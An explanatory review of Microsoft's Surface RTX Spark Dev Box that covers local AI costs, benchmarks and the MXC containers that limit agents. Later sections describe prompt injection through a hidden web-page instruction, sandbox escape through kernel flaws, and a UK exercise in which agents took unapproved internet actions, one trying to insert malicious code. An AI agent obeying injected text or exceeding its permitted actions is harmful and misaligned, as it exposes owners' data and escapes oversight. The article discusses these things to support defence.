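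Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, advises against using this version for production work. Sneddon (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark laptops can now run Ubuntu (experimentally)*, reports that sleep mode is unreliable and that the system reserves half of the memory for the graphics processor until the owner runs a script to change it. Installing Linux is evidently not enough to get the single memory pool that Pfeiffer describes. The installation also requires turning off device encryption, which a company with confidential code may not allow. NVIDIA warns that some hardware and programs won't work and has set no date for the experiment to end.

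NVIDIA recommends the DGX Spark to developers who need a Linux environment. The Dev Box makes more sense for someone who can train models in WSL 2 but also writes Windows software or has an employer that requires Windows, because it replaces two computers. Someone who would spend nearly all day in WSL 2 would get little benefit from the extra layer of software.

### Earlier Arm developer kits

Microsoft's previous small Arm desktop, the Windows Dev Kit 2023, cost $599 and came out when few Arm PCs were powerful enough to compile and test programs. It didn't support CUDA and had too little memory for larger AI models.

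In May 2024 Qualcomm announced a faster successor, the $899 Snapdragon Dev Kit. Deliveries slipped by months, and only some buyers received one. Qualcomm canceled the product in October 2024, refunded customers and admitted that the kit hadn't met the company's standards. According to da Costa in *Microsoft’s Surface RTX Spark Dev Box Fills Qualcomm’s Windows Arm Void*, reported hardware quality problems contributed to the cancellation. The kit had also lost much of its purpose by then, because laptops with the same family of chips had gone on sale in June.

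The Verge's *Microsoft created the mini Surface dev box that Qualcomm couldn’t* presents the new machine as the one Qualcomm failed to deliver. The two are similar in hardware, as small Arm desktops for developers, but less so in purpose. Few people will spend $5,999 on a Dev Box only to check that their program runs on Arm, and they don't need to. NVIDIA tells developers that they can start porting on any existing Windows on Arm computer and need RTX Spark only for the final tests. Buyers will need local AI work to justify the price, and for that work the missing PyTorch release matters more than the number of ordinary Windows programs that run on Arm.

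## How does it serve Microsoft's plan for AI agents that run on the PC?

Microsoft wants developers to run routine agent work on a capable PC of their own and "reserve frontier model calls for truly frontier problems", which need the strongest cloud models. When it announced the Dev Box, it argued that agents need a lot of computing and that "every iteration can incur cloud costs", even when a weaker model would do.

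The argument is stronger for agents than it was for chatbots. A chatbot usually answers a question with one model call, but the leap-year repair took 30. Many of those calls were only for simple choices, such as which file to open next, and a weaker model can often make those.

Pavan Davuluri, who runs Windows and Surface at Microsoft, promised "unmetered intelligence" at the October event, according to *Microsoft Touts ‘Hybrid Intelligence,’ Agent Security Push And New AI PCs* (Millward, 2026). The phrase refers to models that run on the customer's own PC without per-token charges.

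### How local and cloud models divide the work

Microsoft calls the combination of local and cloud AI "hybrid intelligence". Its October 7 post, *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, describes agents that run locally "when it makes sense" and turn to the cloud when they need to. A developer can choose between the two for each task or use a router, which estimates how hard a request is and sends it to a local or a cloud model. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that Microsoft planned to release an experimental preview of HydraFusion, a router from its subsidiary GitHub, for Windows in October.

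It is hard to judge in advance how difficult a request is. "Fix the failing test" might take one changed line or a week of redesign. With code, an agent can try the local model first and switch to the cloud model if the tests fail. That doesn't work for a task without an automatic check, such as summarizing a contract, because a wrong summary can look as good as a right one.

Switching to the cloud late in a task also saves less than one might expect. Suppose the local model handles the first 20 calls of the leap-year repair and the cloud model handles the last ten. Each call includes the whole conversation so far, so the cloud model receives about 590,000 of the task's 1.17 million tokens, or half the text, in a third of the calls. This is one reason Microsoft's figure of "up to 20% of workloads" means little unless it specifies a unit, such as calls or tokens.

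The first of those ten calls contains 50,000 tokens, including the contents of every file the local model has opened. A developer who chose a local model to keep code private therefore has to turn off automatic routing, or allow it only for code that is allowed to leave the company.

The cloud model can also start by writing a plan from a short description of the problem, which the local model then carries out. This keeps more of the private code on the machine, but the plan may be wrong because the cloud model doesn't have most of the code.

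### Why would a cloud company promote this?

Microsoft can benefit from encouraging customers to send its cloud less work, even though it runs one of the largest cloud businesses, because some calls to its cloud bring in no extra revenue. Many customers pay a fixed subscription for Copilot. When Copilot does a task on the customer's PC, the customer supplies the chip and the electricity, and Microsoft keeps more of its data-center capacity for customers who pay by use.

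*Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI* (Herrera, 2026) gives an example from Jacob Andreou, the head of Copilot. Copilot could collect the files someone needs for a tax return from all over a laptop without using the cloud, which would be cheaper and faster. Under a fixed subscription, Microsoft would keep much of the saving.

Microsoft also has a stronger position in operating systems than in AI models. Herrera notes that Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI has weakened, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lead in the most advanced language models. If agents ran entirely in those companies' data centers, users' choice of operating system would matter little. An agent that needs a PC's files, programs and graphics processor gives Windows a role no matter who made the model. The title of Thurrott's *Hybrid AI Agents, Orchestration, and the Real Reason Microsoft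 is Fixing Windows* also links agents to Microsoft's work on Windows.

Microsoft also wants to compete with Apple, and local AI gives it a reason to ask developers to switch from Macs. Millward reports that Microsoft offered buyers of the Surface Laptop Ultra up to $1,000 for trading in a MacBook Pro, in a promotion that ran until November 23.

Some are sceptical of the plan. Gadget Hacks' *Microsoft Build 2026 Windows AI Strategy* (2026) asked whether it was a platform shift or repackaging. One reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's June report on the Dev Box called the machine just a DGX Spark with more control for the manufacturer. Another pointed out that GitHub Copilot's agents run in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and asked why anybody would need an expensive PC for them. That is a good objection for developers who are happy with Copilot's cloud agents, but it doesn't apply to agent programs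 that run on the PC and can use a local model.

The charge of repackaging applies more to Copilot than to MXC (Microsoft Execution Containers), the software that limits what an agent can access. In October, Copilot's hybrid features were still due "in the coming months", while MXC was already available as an open-source library. MXC also runs on Linux and macOS, and competitors' agents can use it. Microsoft sells the tools for managing MXC, so customers are more likely to become dependent on those tools than on MXC itself.

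### From Copilot+ PCs to the Dev Box

Microsoft's first big attempt at local AI was the Copilot+ PC, a label it introduced in May 2024. To qualify, a PC needed at least 16 GB of memory and a neural processing unit (NPU) that could do 40 trillion operations per second. These low-power processors suit small models that caption speech, blur the background of a video call or edit a photo. They weren't designed for a coding model with 27 billion parameters, which wouldn't fit in 16 GB of memory alongside Windows anyway.

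According to Davuluri, these PCs make up more than 40% of the laptops manufacturers build for business, and they run over 2 trillion inferences a month. That can amount to little use per PC, because one inference can be as small as processing a single video frame. At 30 frames per second, an hour-long call takes 108,000 inferences, so about 19 million hours of calls would account for the total. Spread over tens of millions of PCs, that is less than an hour each per month.

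The figures are therefore not evidence that people wanted local language models. In *Windows 11's Hybrid Intelligence features will breathe new life into Copilot+ PCs*, Bowden (2026) describes the period before October 2026 as one of stagnation.

The Dev Box has eight times the memory required for a Copilot+ PC and about six times the required peak speed for eight-bit arithmetic. It also lets developers choose their own models, whereas most Copilot+ features come with a model that Microsoft picked.

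However, the Dev Box may not qualify as a Copilot+ PC, because the desktop version of RTX Spark apparently has no NPU. Millward writes that Copilot's hybrid features are for Copilot+ PCs. Unless Microsoft relaxes the NPU requirement, the Dev Box could lack some local AI features that an ordinary office laptop has, even though it is Microsoft's most capable small desktop for local AI.

In November 2025, Microsoft turned from AI features to agents. Davuluri wrote that Windows would become an "agentic OS", and customers reacted badly (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft 2.5*). Many users were already complaining about how often Copilot appeared in Windows. At a conference that month, Microsoft nevertheless presented Windows as "the canvas for AI" (Kinnestrand, 2025, *Evolving Windows*).

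The more practical announcements that month concerned how agents would work on a PC. Microsoft was testing an agent workspace, a separate area of Windows for agents to work in, and agent connectors, which link agents to tools. Requests to the connectors pass through a layer of Windows that handles consent and keeps records. These features were useful even to an agent whose model ran in the cloud. With the Dev Box, a fairly large model could run on the same PC as the agent.

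Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, opened the Build conference in June 2026 with Windows, which Gadget Hacks noted was unusual. Microsoft announced the Dev Box and the first preview of MXC on the same day. Developers can leave an agent running on the Dev Box for hours and use MXC to find out which permissions it needs before releasing it to customers.

On October 7 Microsoft added the router and several local models. One is MAI Code 1.1 Flash, a coding model that Microsoft shrank by about 80% by storing it at three bits per parameter. It accepts a context of 256,000 tokens. Another is a version of Nvidia's Nemotron with more than 70 billion parameters, stored at two bits each, which uses just over 20 GB of memory. Microsoft is also preparing DeepSeek V4 Flash for RTX Spark.

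Of these models, V4 Flash is the best reason to buy 128 GB. Even at three bits per parameter it would take 107 GB, which leaves almost nothing for a cache, so the Dev Box will need a version closer to two bits, like the one Ivanov tested. The Nemotron model would fit easily in a cheaper RTX Spark machine with 64 GB.

Microsoft presents RTX Spark PCs, the class that includes the Dev Box, as less capable than the cloud. It says they offer last year's frontier capabilities, while DGX Station PCs, much larger Windows machines due later in 2026, offer last quarter's.

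### Where Windows checks an agent's work

As in the leap-year repair, the model only writes requests, such as "run the date tests". The agent program and its tools open the files and contact the websites, so limits should apply to them.

Suppose the developer at the insurance company uses a coding agent that runs its commands in MXC containers. The policy lets those commands change the code repository but only read the development tools and the settings of the live premium system. The commands can download software only from the company's package server.

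| The model's request | Where it runs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Run the failing test | In a container | The test runs, because it needs only the repository and the tools |
| Correct the file that handles dates | In a container | Windows allows the change |
| Turn off the date check in the live system's settings | In a container | Windows refuses, because the settings are read-only |
| Download an older version of the library | In a container | This works only if the company's server has it |
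| Search the web for the error message | In the agent program, outside the container | MXC doesn't check it |
| Send the fix to the shared repository | In the agent program | The agent waits for the developer to confirm |

The third request resembles an example in Microsoft's October 7 post, *Microsoft Execution Containers*. In that example, an agent has to update a website and decides that the quickest way is to change the server's configuration. The change makes sense for the task but exceeds what the developer meant to allow. The container blocks it "regardless of what the model, generated code, plugin, or tool decides to do".

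After a refusal, the agent gets an error message instead of a result. Millward reports that agents will be able to explain which permission is missing, ask a user or administrator for it, or choose a safe alternative. But someone who gets 40 requests in an afternoon may start approving them without reading them.

In Microsoft's coding agent example from *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, the agent runs in the user's own session and its tool calls "can run inside containers". Any part outside the container keeps the developer's normal rights. MXC can close this gap by containing the entire agent, but the policy must then let the agent reach the model server on the same machine.

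A permitted tool can do harm too. If the policy lets Git use a network, MXC can limit which servers Git contacts, but it doesn't check whether the code Git sends them should leave the company.

### How MXC isolates a process

On an ordinary PC, a program that a developer runs can open nearly anything the developer can, including family photos, saved passwords and files from other projects. An agent's commands get the same access by default.

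MXC reads a policy from a settings file and starts the command in a container with fewer rights. Its process containers build on AppContainer, a Windows feature from 2012. When a program inside one tries to open a file, Windows allows it only if both the user's permissions and the container's do. Programs that the first one starts stay in the container by default, so a test script can't get around the policy just by starting another program. The policy is outside the container, where the agent can't edit it.

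In a short example from Microsoft's documentation for the June preview, a Python script gets read-only access to the installed tools and can write only to a temporary folder. The policy turns off outgoing network connections and stops the script after 30 seconds. Other settings control access to the clipboard and the display. The build instructions cover Windows on Arm, so MXC shouldn't need emulation on the Dev Box.

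Process isolation is the lightest of several kinds of containment described in Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026).

| Containment | What separates the agent from the user's work | Intended use | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Reduced rights for a program in the user's own session | Coding agents that run many short commands | Early preview |
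| Session isolation | A separate Windows account with its own desktop and clipboard | Long jobs alongside the user's work | Early preview, at first without an interactive desktop |
| Micro-VM | A small virtual machine | Sensitive data and untrusted code | Planned |
| Linux containers | Limits on Linux programs in WSL | AI tools made for Linux | Planned |
| Windows 365 for Agents | A separate PC in Microsoft's cloud | Large groups of company agents | Available, with MXC support planned |

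Stronger separation usually takes more time or memory. A process container starts quickly, which matters when an agent runs hundreds of commands, but it shares the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the PC. A flaw in the kernel could let a program escape the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker would also have to break through the software that separates it from Windows. In its June post, Microsoft acknowledges that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes and gives this as a reason to develop micro-VMs.

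In June, Microsoft warned that some of MXC's policies were too permissive and that nobody should treat them as security boundaries yet. On Windows, the preview couldn't filter connections by host or exclude particular folders within a permitted area.

MXC became generally available on Windows 11 on October 7, which normally means Microsoft considers a product ready for everyday business use. According to the October post, policies can specify network destinations, so Microsoft has apparently filled that gap. Millward said virtual machines were still a future option, so a developer who plans to run untrusted code should check which kinds of container the released version supports.

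By October, MXC worked with GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, OpenClaw (an open-source agent that people run on their own computers) and LM Studio (a program for running local models). Support for Anthropic's Claude Code was still to come.

It is less clear how well MXC suits the Dev Box's heavier jobs. An agent that starts a fine-tuning run inside a container needs access to the graphics processor from there, and neither the June post nor the preview's main documentation page mentions such access. The model server is a smaller problem because it can run outside the container. A developer who wants an agent to train models overnight should test the setup with a short run first.

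### What can an administrator see and stop?

MXC limits one agent on one machine, while Agent 365, which Microsoft launched in May, is meant to give a company control over all its agents. Chiappetta and Killian describe it as a way for administrators to discover, monitor and govern them. Microsoft began with OpenClaw agents on Windows PCs and planned to add Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, which works from the command line.

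Discovery matters because a developer can install an agent in minutes without telling anyone. If the insurance company has 30 Dev Boxes, its security team first needs to know which agents are on them. Microsoft says its software will then show what an agent did, which tools it used and which files or services it accessed.

Such a record is useful only if Windows can distinguish the agent from the person. If both use the developer's account, a log entry for a deleted customer file doesn't show which of them deleted it. In session isolation, the agent has its own account, and Windows records its activity under that account. The account can be local to the PC or in Entra, Microsoft's identity service. For agents that run in the user's own session, Microsoft plans to tag the processes they start.

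Administrators can block agents' actions as well as record them. With Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company PCs, they will be able to require MXC containers, set rules for files and control how Windows handles an agent's request to create a container. For example, they could block every agent on the 30 machines from accessing the folder with customer records, even if individual developers allow it.

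In October, Microsoft said that the Intune policies, the Agent 365 controls for local agents and the Entra feature that separates agents from users would all arrive "soon". Until they do, a company with Dev Boxes can contain agents on each machine but may have to maintain the policies itself. A developer who works alone can use MXC without any of these services.

### What running locally protects, and what it doesn't

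With a local model, no provider receives the insurance company's code, so a breach at a provider can't expose it. But the data now depends on the security of one small computer. A thief who takes the Dev Box could also get the code, the conversation logs and a model fine-tuned on company data. Microsoft includes BitLocker, which encrypts the drive, and builds the machine to its "secured-core" standard, which protects the software that runs before and beneath Windows. Encryption helps most when the computer is off or locked, and it doesn't protect files from an agent running in a signed-in developer's account.

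Hostile instructions are a problem whether the model runs on the PC or in the cloud. A language model receives the developer's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't. For example, a page about leap-year bugs could contain a hidden instruction to upload the files the agent is working on, and an agent that reads the page might follow it.

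The damage malicious instructions can do depends on what the agent can reach. If it can read private code and contact any website, the instructions may get it to upload that code to the attacker's site. If every tool that uses the network runs in a container and can reach only the company's package server, the instructions may still mislead the model, but the upload fails. Microsoft says Defender, its antivirus program, also protects against such instructions in real time, but its June post gives no detection rate.

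Overly broad permissions can cause trouble even without an attacker. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, describes a cybersecurity exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that nobody had approved. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. The test environment allowed more than the testers intended, so the agents didn't have to escape from it.

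That was 8% of the runs, but the rate would probably be much lower for ordinary programming, since the exercise gave the agents a hacking task. The cause still applies to the Dev Box, because a developer's PC often holds keys to code repositories, cloud accounts and databases, and an agent that runs with the developer's rights may be able to use them all.

*If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft secured an agent that looks after cloud systems. Having a person review each action made the agent safer but less independent. Giving it standing credentials, which stay valid until revoked, let it work alone but increased the risk. Microsoft moved the controls out of the model and into the software around it. On a Dev Box, a developer can do something similar by keeping stored keys out of the agent's containers and issuing a key that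 works for one repository and expires the same day.

Open-weight models can make some risks worse. The provider of a cloud model can watch for misuse, block a request or correct a fault for every customer at once, but on a Dev Box the owner has to arrange this. People can also alter an open-weight model to remove its refusals and share the result under a similar name, so it is safer to download models from the original publisher.

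Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data is harmless, so the bank that trains a model on its own bug fixes should afterwards test the model's safeguards as well as its coding skill. For example, it could check whether the model still refuses to write a customer's password into a log file.

Local models are weaker than the best cloud models, so they are less likely to escape a container on their own. That is only slightly reassuring, because a weak model can still download and run a harmful program that a skilled person wrote.

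### Stopping a model in the middle of a task

Three days after the Windows event, Nadella published *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, an essay that gives the broader reasoning behind these controls. Nadella (2026) argues that engineers can trace traditional software's behavior to particular code but can't yet do this with AI models, and that companies are giving those models sensitive data and important work. He wants companies to treat both closed and open-weight models like employees with powerful access, who may make mistakes or come under someone else's control.

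Companies already give such employees limited rights, log what they do and keep important systems separate. Nadella wants the same for models, with the controls kept outside the model so it can't change them. A second model can help test the first, but relying on it to supervise the first adds another system that nobody fully understands.

*Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the essay sets out seven rules. One calls for an emergency brake, so that an authorized person can always stop a model in the middle of a task. Free Press Journal's *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'* also lists tamper-proof logs, independent audits and the disclosure of security failures among the proposals.

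The argument suits Microsoft's business. If customers shouldn't rely on a model maker's assurances, they need containers, identities and monitoring, and Microsoft sells much of that. But the British exercise also supports the argument, since the agents' instructions didn't keep them within the limits their testers intended.

An owner at the desk can easily stop a local agent by closing the agent program, shutting down the model server or unplugging the Dev Box. With a cloud agent, the customer depends on the provider's controls. MXC also lets software stop a session container or end a command after a set time. Microsoft's June post doesn't describe a button that lets an administrator halt a running agent on all of a company's PCs at once, which is what Nadella's rule would require in a large company.

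Being able to stop an agent is also less useful when nobody is watching, and a main attraction of the Dev Box is that agents can work overnight. A developer can partly make up for the lack of supervision by limiting how long the agent runs, how many steps it takes and what it may change. If an agent stops halfway through the leap-year repair, Git can restore the old code, provided the agent couldn't alter the saved history, but nothing on the Dev Box can recall an email or undo a payment that the agent has already sent.

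## When does it cost less than cloud computing or another local machine?

The Dev Box can cost less than the cloud if it runs almost around the clock, but for one developer with an ordinary workload, renting the same model in the cloud is far cheaper. Microsoft's $5,999 price includes the computer, Windows 11 Pro and the preinstalled tools, but not a monitor, keyboard, sales tax or paid subscriptions.

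Some of the Dev Box's price probably reflects a shortage of memory chips, which AI data centers buy in huge quantities. According to StorageReview's *Intel Arc Pro B70 Review*, the shortage raised the price of the B70, a 32 GB graphics card, from $949 in March to more than $1,100. The price of Nvidia's 24 GB RTX Pro 4000 rose above $2,000.

Nvidia launched the DGX Spark at $3,999 in October 2025, with the same amount of memory as Microsoft's Dev Box and nearly the same chip. A year later, Microsoft charges $2,000 more. The shortage may explain part of the difference, but Microsoft hasn't said how much, and it announced no earlier price to compare against.

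### What would the same tokens cost in the cloud?

The ASUS ProArt GR1X generated a total of 40 tokens per second across eight requests with Qwen3.8 27B. At that rate, a machine running nonstop generates about 3.5 million tokens a day. At an illustrative price of $1 per million output tokens, that output is worth about $3.50, so the Dev Box would take more than four and a half years to recover its price.

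That calculation leaves out electricity. A machine that draws 100 watts all day uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours, which cost 43 cents at an assumed 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. With electricity included, break-even takes almost five and a half years.

Actual prices are mostly higher than $1 per million output tokens. OpenRouter passes requests to companies that host models. On November 24, its *Qwen3.8 27B* page listed 23 hosts, which charged between $0.45 and $3.20. The average price, weighted by traffic, was about $2.08. At that price, the Dev Box breaks even in 2.4 years after accounting for electricity costs.

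The hosted model is also faster for a single user. The median host on the list generated 60 tokens per second, compared with 13.1 on the ASUS. Some hosts store the model at eight bits per parameter, which may preserve more accuracy than the four-bit file StorageReview tested.

### Agents mostly pay for input

An agent's bill depends heavily on how much the model reads. *Qwen3.8 27B*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, reports 9.87 billion input tokens and 128 million output tokens for one set of tests, a ratio of 77 to one. In the leap-year repair, the ratio was 78 to one.

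Each call resends the whole conversation, so input grows faster than the number of steps. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* describes a larger Qwen model that took 64 steps per task, up from 14 for its predecessor. Input grew 15-fold with less than five times as many steps.

After discounts for repeated text, OpenRouter customers paid an average of about 7 cents per million input tokens. At that rate, the leap-year repair's 1.17 million input tokens would cost about 8 cents. Its 15,000 output tokens would add about 3 cents. At the host with the lowest average input price, the whole repair would cost less than 4 cents.

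The repeated input costs almost nothing to process on the Dev Box, so counting input makes the machine a better buy. The table shows how long it would take to earn back $5,999 after paying for electricity, assuming the ASUS speeds and 20 minutes per repair for a single agent.

| Workload | Repairs | Break-even at 11 cents per repair | Break-even at 4 cents per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight agents at once, nonstop | 230 a day | 8 months | 2 years |
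| One agent at a time, nonstop | 72 a day | 2.2 years | 7 years |
| One developer, office hours | 10 per working day | 23 years | More than 70 years |

The eight-month figure is optimistic. It rises to 11 months at 28 tokens per second, the low end of the estimate for the Dev Box. Eight long conversations at once would slow the machine further.

Finding that much work is also hard. The consultancy Enterprise DNA reports that companies typically use the graphics processors behind their internal AI tools 18% to 35% of the time. At those rates, eight months becomes roughly two to three and a half years. GEICO's *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive* compares running your own model to renting a car and paying by the token to taking a rideshare. The rental is cheaper for a two-week road trip, but not for one trip to the grocery store.

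Overnight jobs would fill the idle hours, but cloud companies discount those too. Doubleword charges $1.50 per million output tokens for *Qwen3.8-27B FP8* with results within 24 hours, half its real-time price. That delay is fine for summarizing 10,000 bug reports, but not for an agent, which needs each answer before it can take the next step.

Long break-even times are risky because cloud prices can fall. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announced a 20% cut from the previous version's price. But new open-weight models can make a machine more useful after its owner has paid for it. In Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B*, the newer model scores 52 on the company's general index and the older one scores 30, although the newer model has fewer total parameters.

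### Does a faster model pay off sooner?

A small mixture-of-experts model produces more tokens, but each one is worth less. Ivanov measured 95 tokens per second with Qwen3.6 35B-A3B on a GB10 desktop, or 8.2 million a day if it runs nonstop. Qwen3 30B A3B, an older model of similar design, cost $0.50 per million output tokens in June, according to veprompts' *Qwen3 30B A3B API Pricing*. If the newer model costs the same, a day's output is worth $4.10, and the machine breaks even in about four and a half years after subtracting electricity costs.

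When input tokens are included, whether the local machine saves money again depends on how much work there is for it. Input costs $0.12 per million tokens on the same price list. If the host takes 80% off for repeated text, a leap-year repair costs about 4 cents. The local machine could do one in around three minutes, so it would pay for itself in ten months if it ran repairs nonstop. At ten repairs per working day, that would take nearly 60 years. The extra speed saves the developer time but hardly any money. This model also failed almost half of Ivanov's programming attempts.

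The Dev Box compares worst with the cloud on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The programmer Willison (2026) lists the July 31 version at 167 GB, too large for the Dev Box without further compression, and gives a cloud price of $0.27 per million output tokens. Ivanov's heavily compressed copy of V4 Flash generated 20 tokens per second. A full day of output at that speed would cost 47 cents in the cloud, where customers get the uncompressed model. The Dev Box would use 43 cents of electricity to produce the same amount.

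### Renting a graphics processor for fine-tuning

Cloud customers who fine-tune models usually rent a graphics processor by the hour. Enterprise DNA gives a price of $1.50 to $2.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a data-center processor with 80 GB of memory. Modular's *Inference cost* gives a higher price for Amazon's cloud, about $47.76 an hour in October for a server with eight H100s, or $5.97 for each H100.

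An H100 has a theoretical peak of about 990 teraflops with 16-bit numbers, eight times the Dev Box's 125. If both sustain the same share of their peak, 24 hours of training on the Dev Box replaces three hours on a rented H100.

| Price of one H100 | Value of a full day's training on the Dev Box | Break-even after electricity, nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 an hour | $4.50 | 4 years |
| $2.80 an hour | $8.40 | 2.1 years |
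| $5.97 an hour, in a group of eight | $17.91 | 11 months |

The bank's training run on its 5,000 bug fixes would take six to nine hours on the Dev Box and about an hour on a rented H100. Setting up the H100 and downloading the model might add another hour, so each run would cost $3 to $6. At one run a week, the bank would spend at most about $300 a year on rentals.

Speed also affects how many ideas a developer can test. Three runs with a 70-billion-parameter model could occupy the Dev Box for most of a week, but a rented H100 could finish them within a day. Local training makes more sense for many short experiments on small models, where setting up a rental takes longer than the training, or if the bank won't let its code leave the building.

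### How good are the models that fit?

Qwen3.8 27B takes up about 16 to 18 GB, a small part of the Dev Box's memory. On some programming tests, it scores close to the leading cloud models. The table compares it with versions of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model.

| Test | Tester | Qwen3.8 27B | Claude Fable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, tasks done through a command line | Artificial Analysis | 79.8% | 91.4% (Fable 5.1) |
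| Coding Index, a combined score | Artificial Analysis | 68.1 | 76.5 (Fable 5) |
| Vibe Code Bench 1.1, building working web applications | Vals AI | 64.8% | 90.4% (Fable 5) |

The Qwen scores are on OpenRouter's page for the model. The Claude scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and from OpenRouter's *Claude Fable 5 (batch)* and *Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so the gap between Qwen and Claude may now be wider.

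The gap is larger for building a whole application than for shorter jobs. The leap-year repair is more like SWE-bench, which tests a model's ability to fix faults in existing open-source projects. Qwen scored 86% on SWE-bench, but 14.2% on moving code from one system to another, 5.6% on the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0, and zero on ProgramBench. Cloud models also do poorly on harder tests. Claude Opus 5 took first place on Terminal-Bench 3.0 with 43.5%, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

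Small differences between scores don't mean much, because scores also depend on the test setup. Vals AI gave Qwen 58.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than 20 points below the Artificial Analysis result on the same test.

Qwen's best scores also require a lot of thinking, which is text the model writes before it answers. With thinking turned off, its Terminal-Bench 2.1 score fell from 79.8% to 49.1%. At the highest thinking setting, Artificial Analysis waited 119 seconds for the first word of an answer from a host writing 64 tokens per second. If nearly all of that time went to thinking, the model wrote about 7,600 tokens before answering, which would take the ASUS almost ten minutes. A developer on a local machine may choose a lower setting to save time and get weaker results than the published ones.

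The Dev Box can also hold most larger models, those with 40 to 150 billion parameters, at four bits per parameter, though the largest leave little memory for a long context. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)* ranks Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and Ling-3.0-flash-VL highest among open-weight models of this size.

The strongest open-weight models don't fit in the Dev Box's memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent Hy4 lead Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. Most people will have to rent a server to run models like these well.

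### What does a finished task cost?

A failed attempt costs tokens and, usually, somebody's time. If an agent can keep trying until it succeeds, and each attempt has the same chance of success, then:

cost per finished task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate + failed attempts per success × cost of handling a failure

For Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $8 per million new input tokens, $0.20 per million cached input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The leap-year repair would cost about $1.36 at those prices if nearly all the repeated text comes from the cache. A local attempt uses less than a cent's worth of electricity.

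If both models succeed as often as they or their predecessors did on Vibe Code Bench (64.8% for Qwen and 90.4% for Fable), the tokens for a finished task would cost $1.51 with Fable and about one cent with Qwen on the Dev Box. But Qwen would fail about 54 times for every 100 successes, compared with 11 times for Fable.

Fable is cheaper overall if a failure costs more than about $3.40 of a developer's time, even without counting the Dev Box's purchase price. At $60 an hour, that is about three and a half minutes. A developer will often need longer to read a faulty fix, work out what went wrong and start again.

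Automatic tests change the result because nobody has to look at most of the failures. The agent can run the tests, reject a bad repair and try again. But further attempts are less likely to succeed than the first, because some tasks are too hard for the model.

It is usually better to send a failed task to a stronger model. If the local model tries every repair first and only the 35% that fail go to Fable, the average cloud bill per repair falls from $1.36 to 48 cents. Saving 88 cents per repair would pay for the Dev Box after about 6,800 repairs, or in less than three years at ten per working day.

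Most of the saving comes from using a smaller model. A developer could send the first attempt to a hosted copy of Qwen for 11 cents and still save 77 cents per repair without buying the $5,999 machine. Running Qwen locally saves only another 11 cents per repair, minus the cost of electricity.

Even the smaller model isn't always cheap. On Artificial Analysis's current index, Qwen3.8 27B cost an average of $3.53 per task at its highest thinking setting, compared with $4.47 for Fable 5.1 at its lowest. Qwen's token prices were far lower, but it used a very large number of tokens. Artificial Analysis calculated Qwen's cost using a price of $0.50 per million input tokens, so a developer with a cheaper host could spend much less.

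### Which local machine suits which buyer?

Prices for these machines change with the cost of memory, and many depend on the configuration. The table lists prices published by early December 2026.

| Machine | Price | Memory for models | Bandwidth, GB per second | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | $5,999 | 128 GB, shared | 273 to about 300 (estimate) | Windows developers who run large models on private data |
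| ASUS ProArt GR1X | Under $6,000 as tested | Up to 128 GB, shared | About 300 | The same developers, and people who generate images |
| MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ | Under $6,000 as tested | Up to 128 GB on this chip, shared | About 300 | The same developers, if it costs less than the other two |
| DGX Spark | $3,999 at its 2025 launch; current price unconfirmed | 128 GB, shared | 273 | People who train and serve models on Linux |
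| Dell Pro Precision with GB10 | Under $6,000 with 64 GB | 64 or 128 GB, shared | 273 | The same Linux users, or those who need only 64 GB |
| Apple Mac Studio | $2,499 on Amazon in August, probably for the basic model | Depends on configuration, shared | 546 in an earlier model | Mac developers who mostly run finished models |
| AMD Ryzen AI Halo | Unconfirmed | Up to 128 GB, shared | 256 | Buyers who want large models and an x86 processor |
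| Corsair FlexPrime V20C | $3,999.99 | 32 GB on the graphics card | 608 | One person running a model of about 27 billion parameters |

The Corsair is the strongest rival for a developer who mainly wants to run Qwen3.8 27B. Voltgrid News gives its price as $3,999.99, which is $2,000 less than the Dev Box, and it generated text 51% faster than the ASUS when handling one request. But its 32 GB of memory leaves only about 15 GB for the cache and working space once the model is loaded, so several agents with long contexts won't fit.

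Four of these Intel cards in one workstation provide 128 GB of graphics memory. At $1,100 each, the cards cost $4,400, and the rest of the computer is extra. StorageReview says they can run 120-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models for many users at once, but calls the card frustrating at times. This setup suits an office with someone who likes maintaining servers. It will be larger than a Dev Box and use much more power.

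The ASUS is the closest substitute for the Dev Box, with the same chip, Windows and up to the same amount of memory. It has 10-gigabit Ethernet, and the reported tests provide independent evidence of its speed. Bithrey recommends it but criticizes its cost and selection of ports. Notebookcheck noticed that ASUS had stopped advertising 140 watts of cooling by the end of August, so a buyer who expects the extra power should look for a long-running test first. Unless the Dev Box is clearly cheaper, there is little reason to choose it over the ASUS other than Microsoft's support, setup or design.

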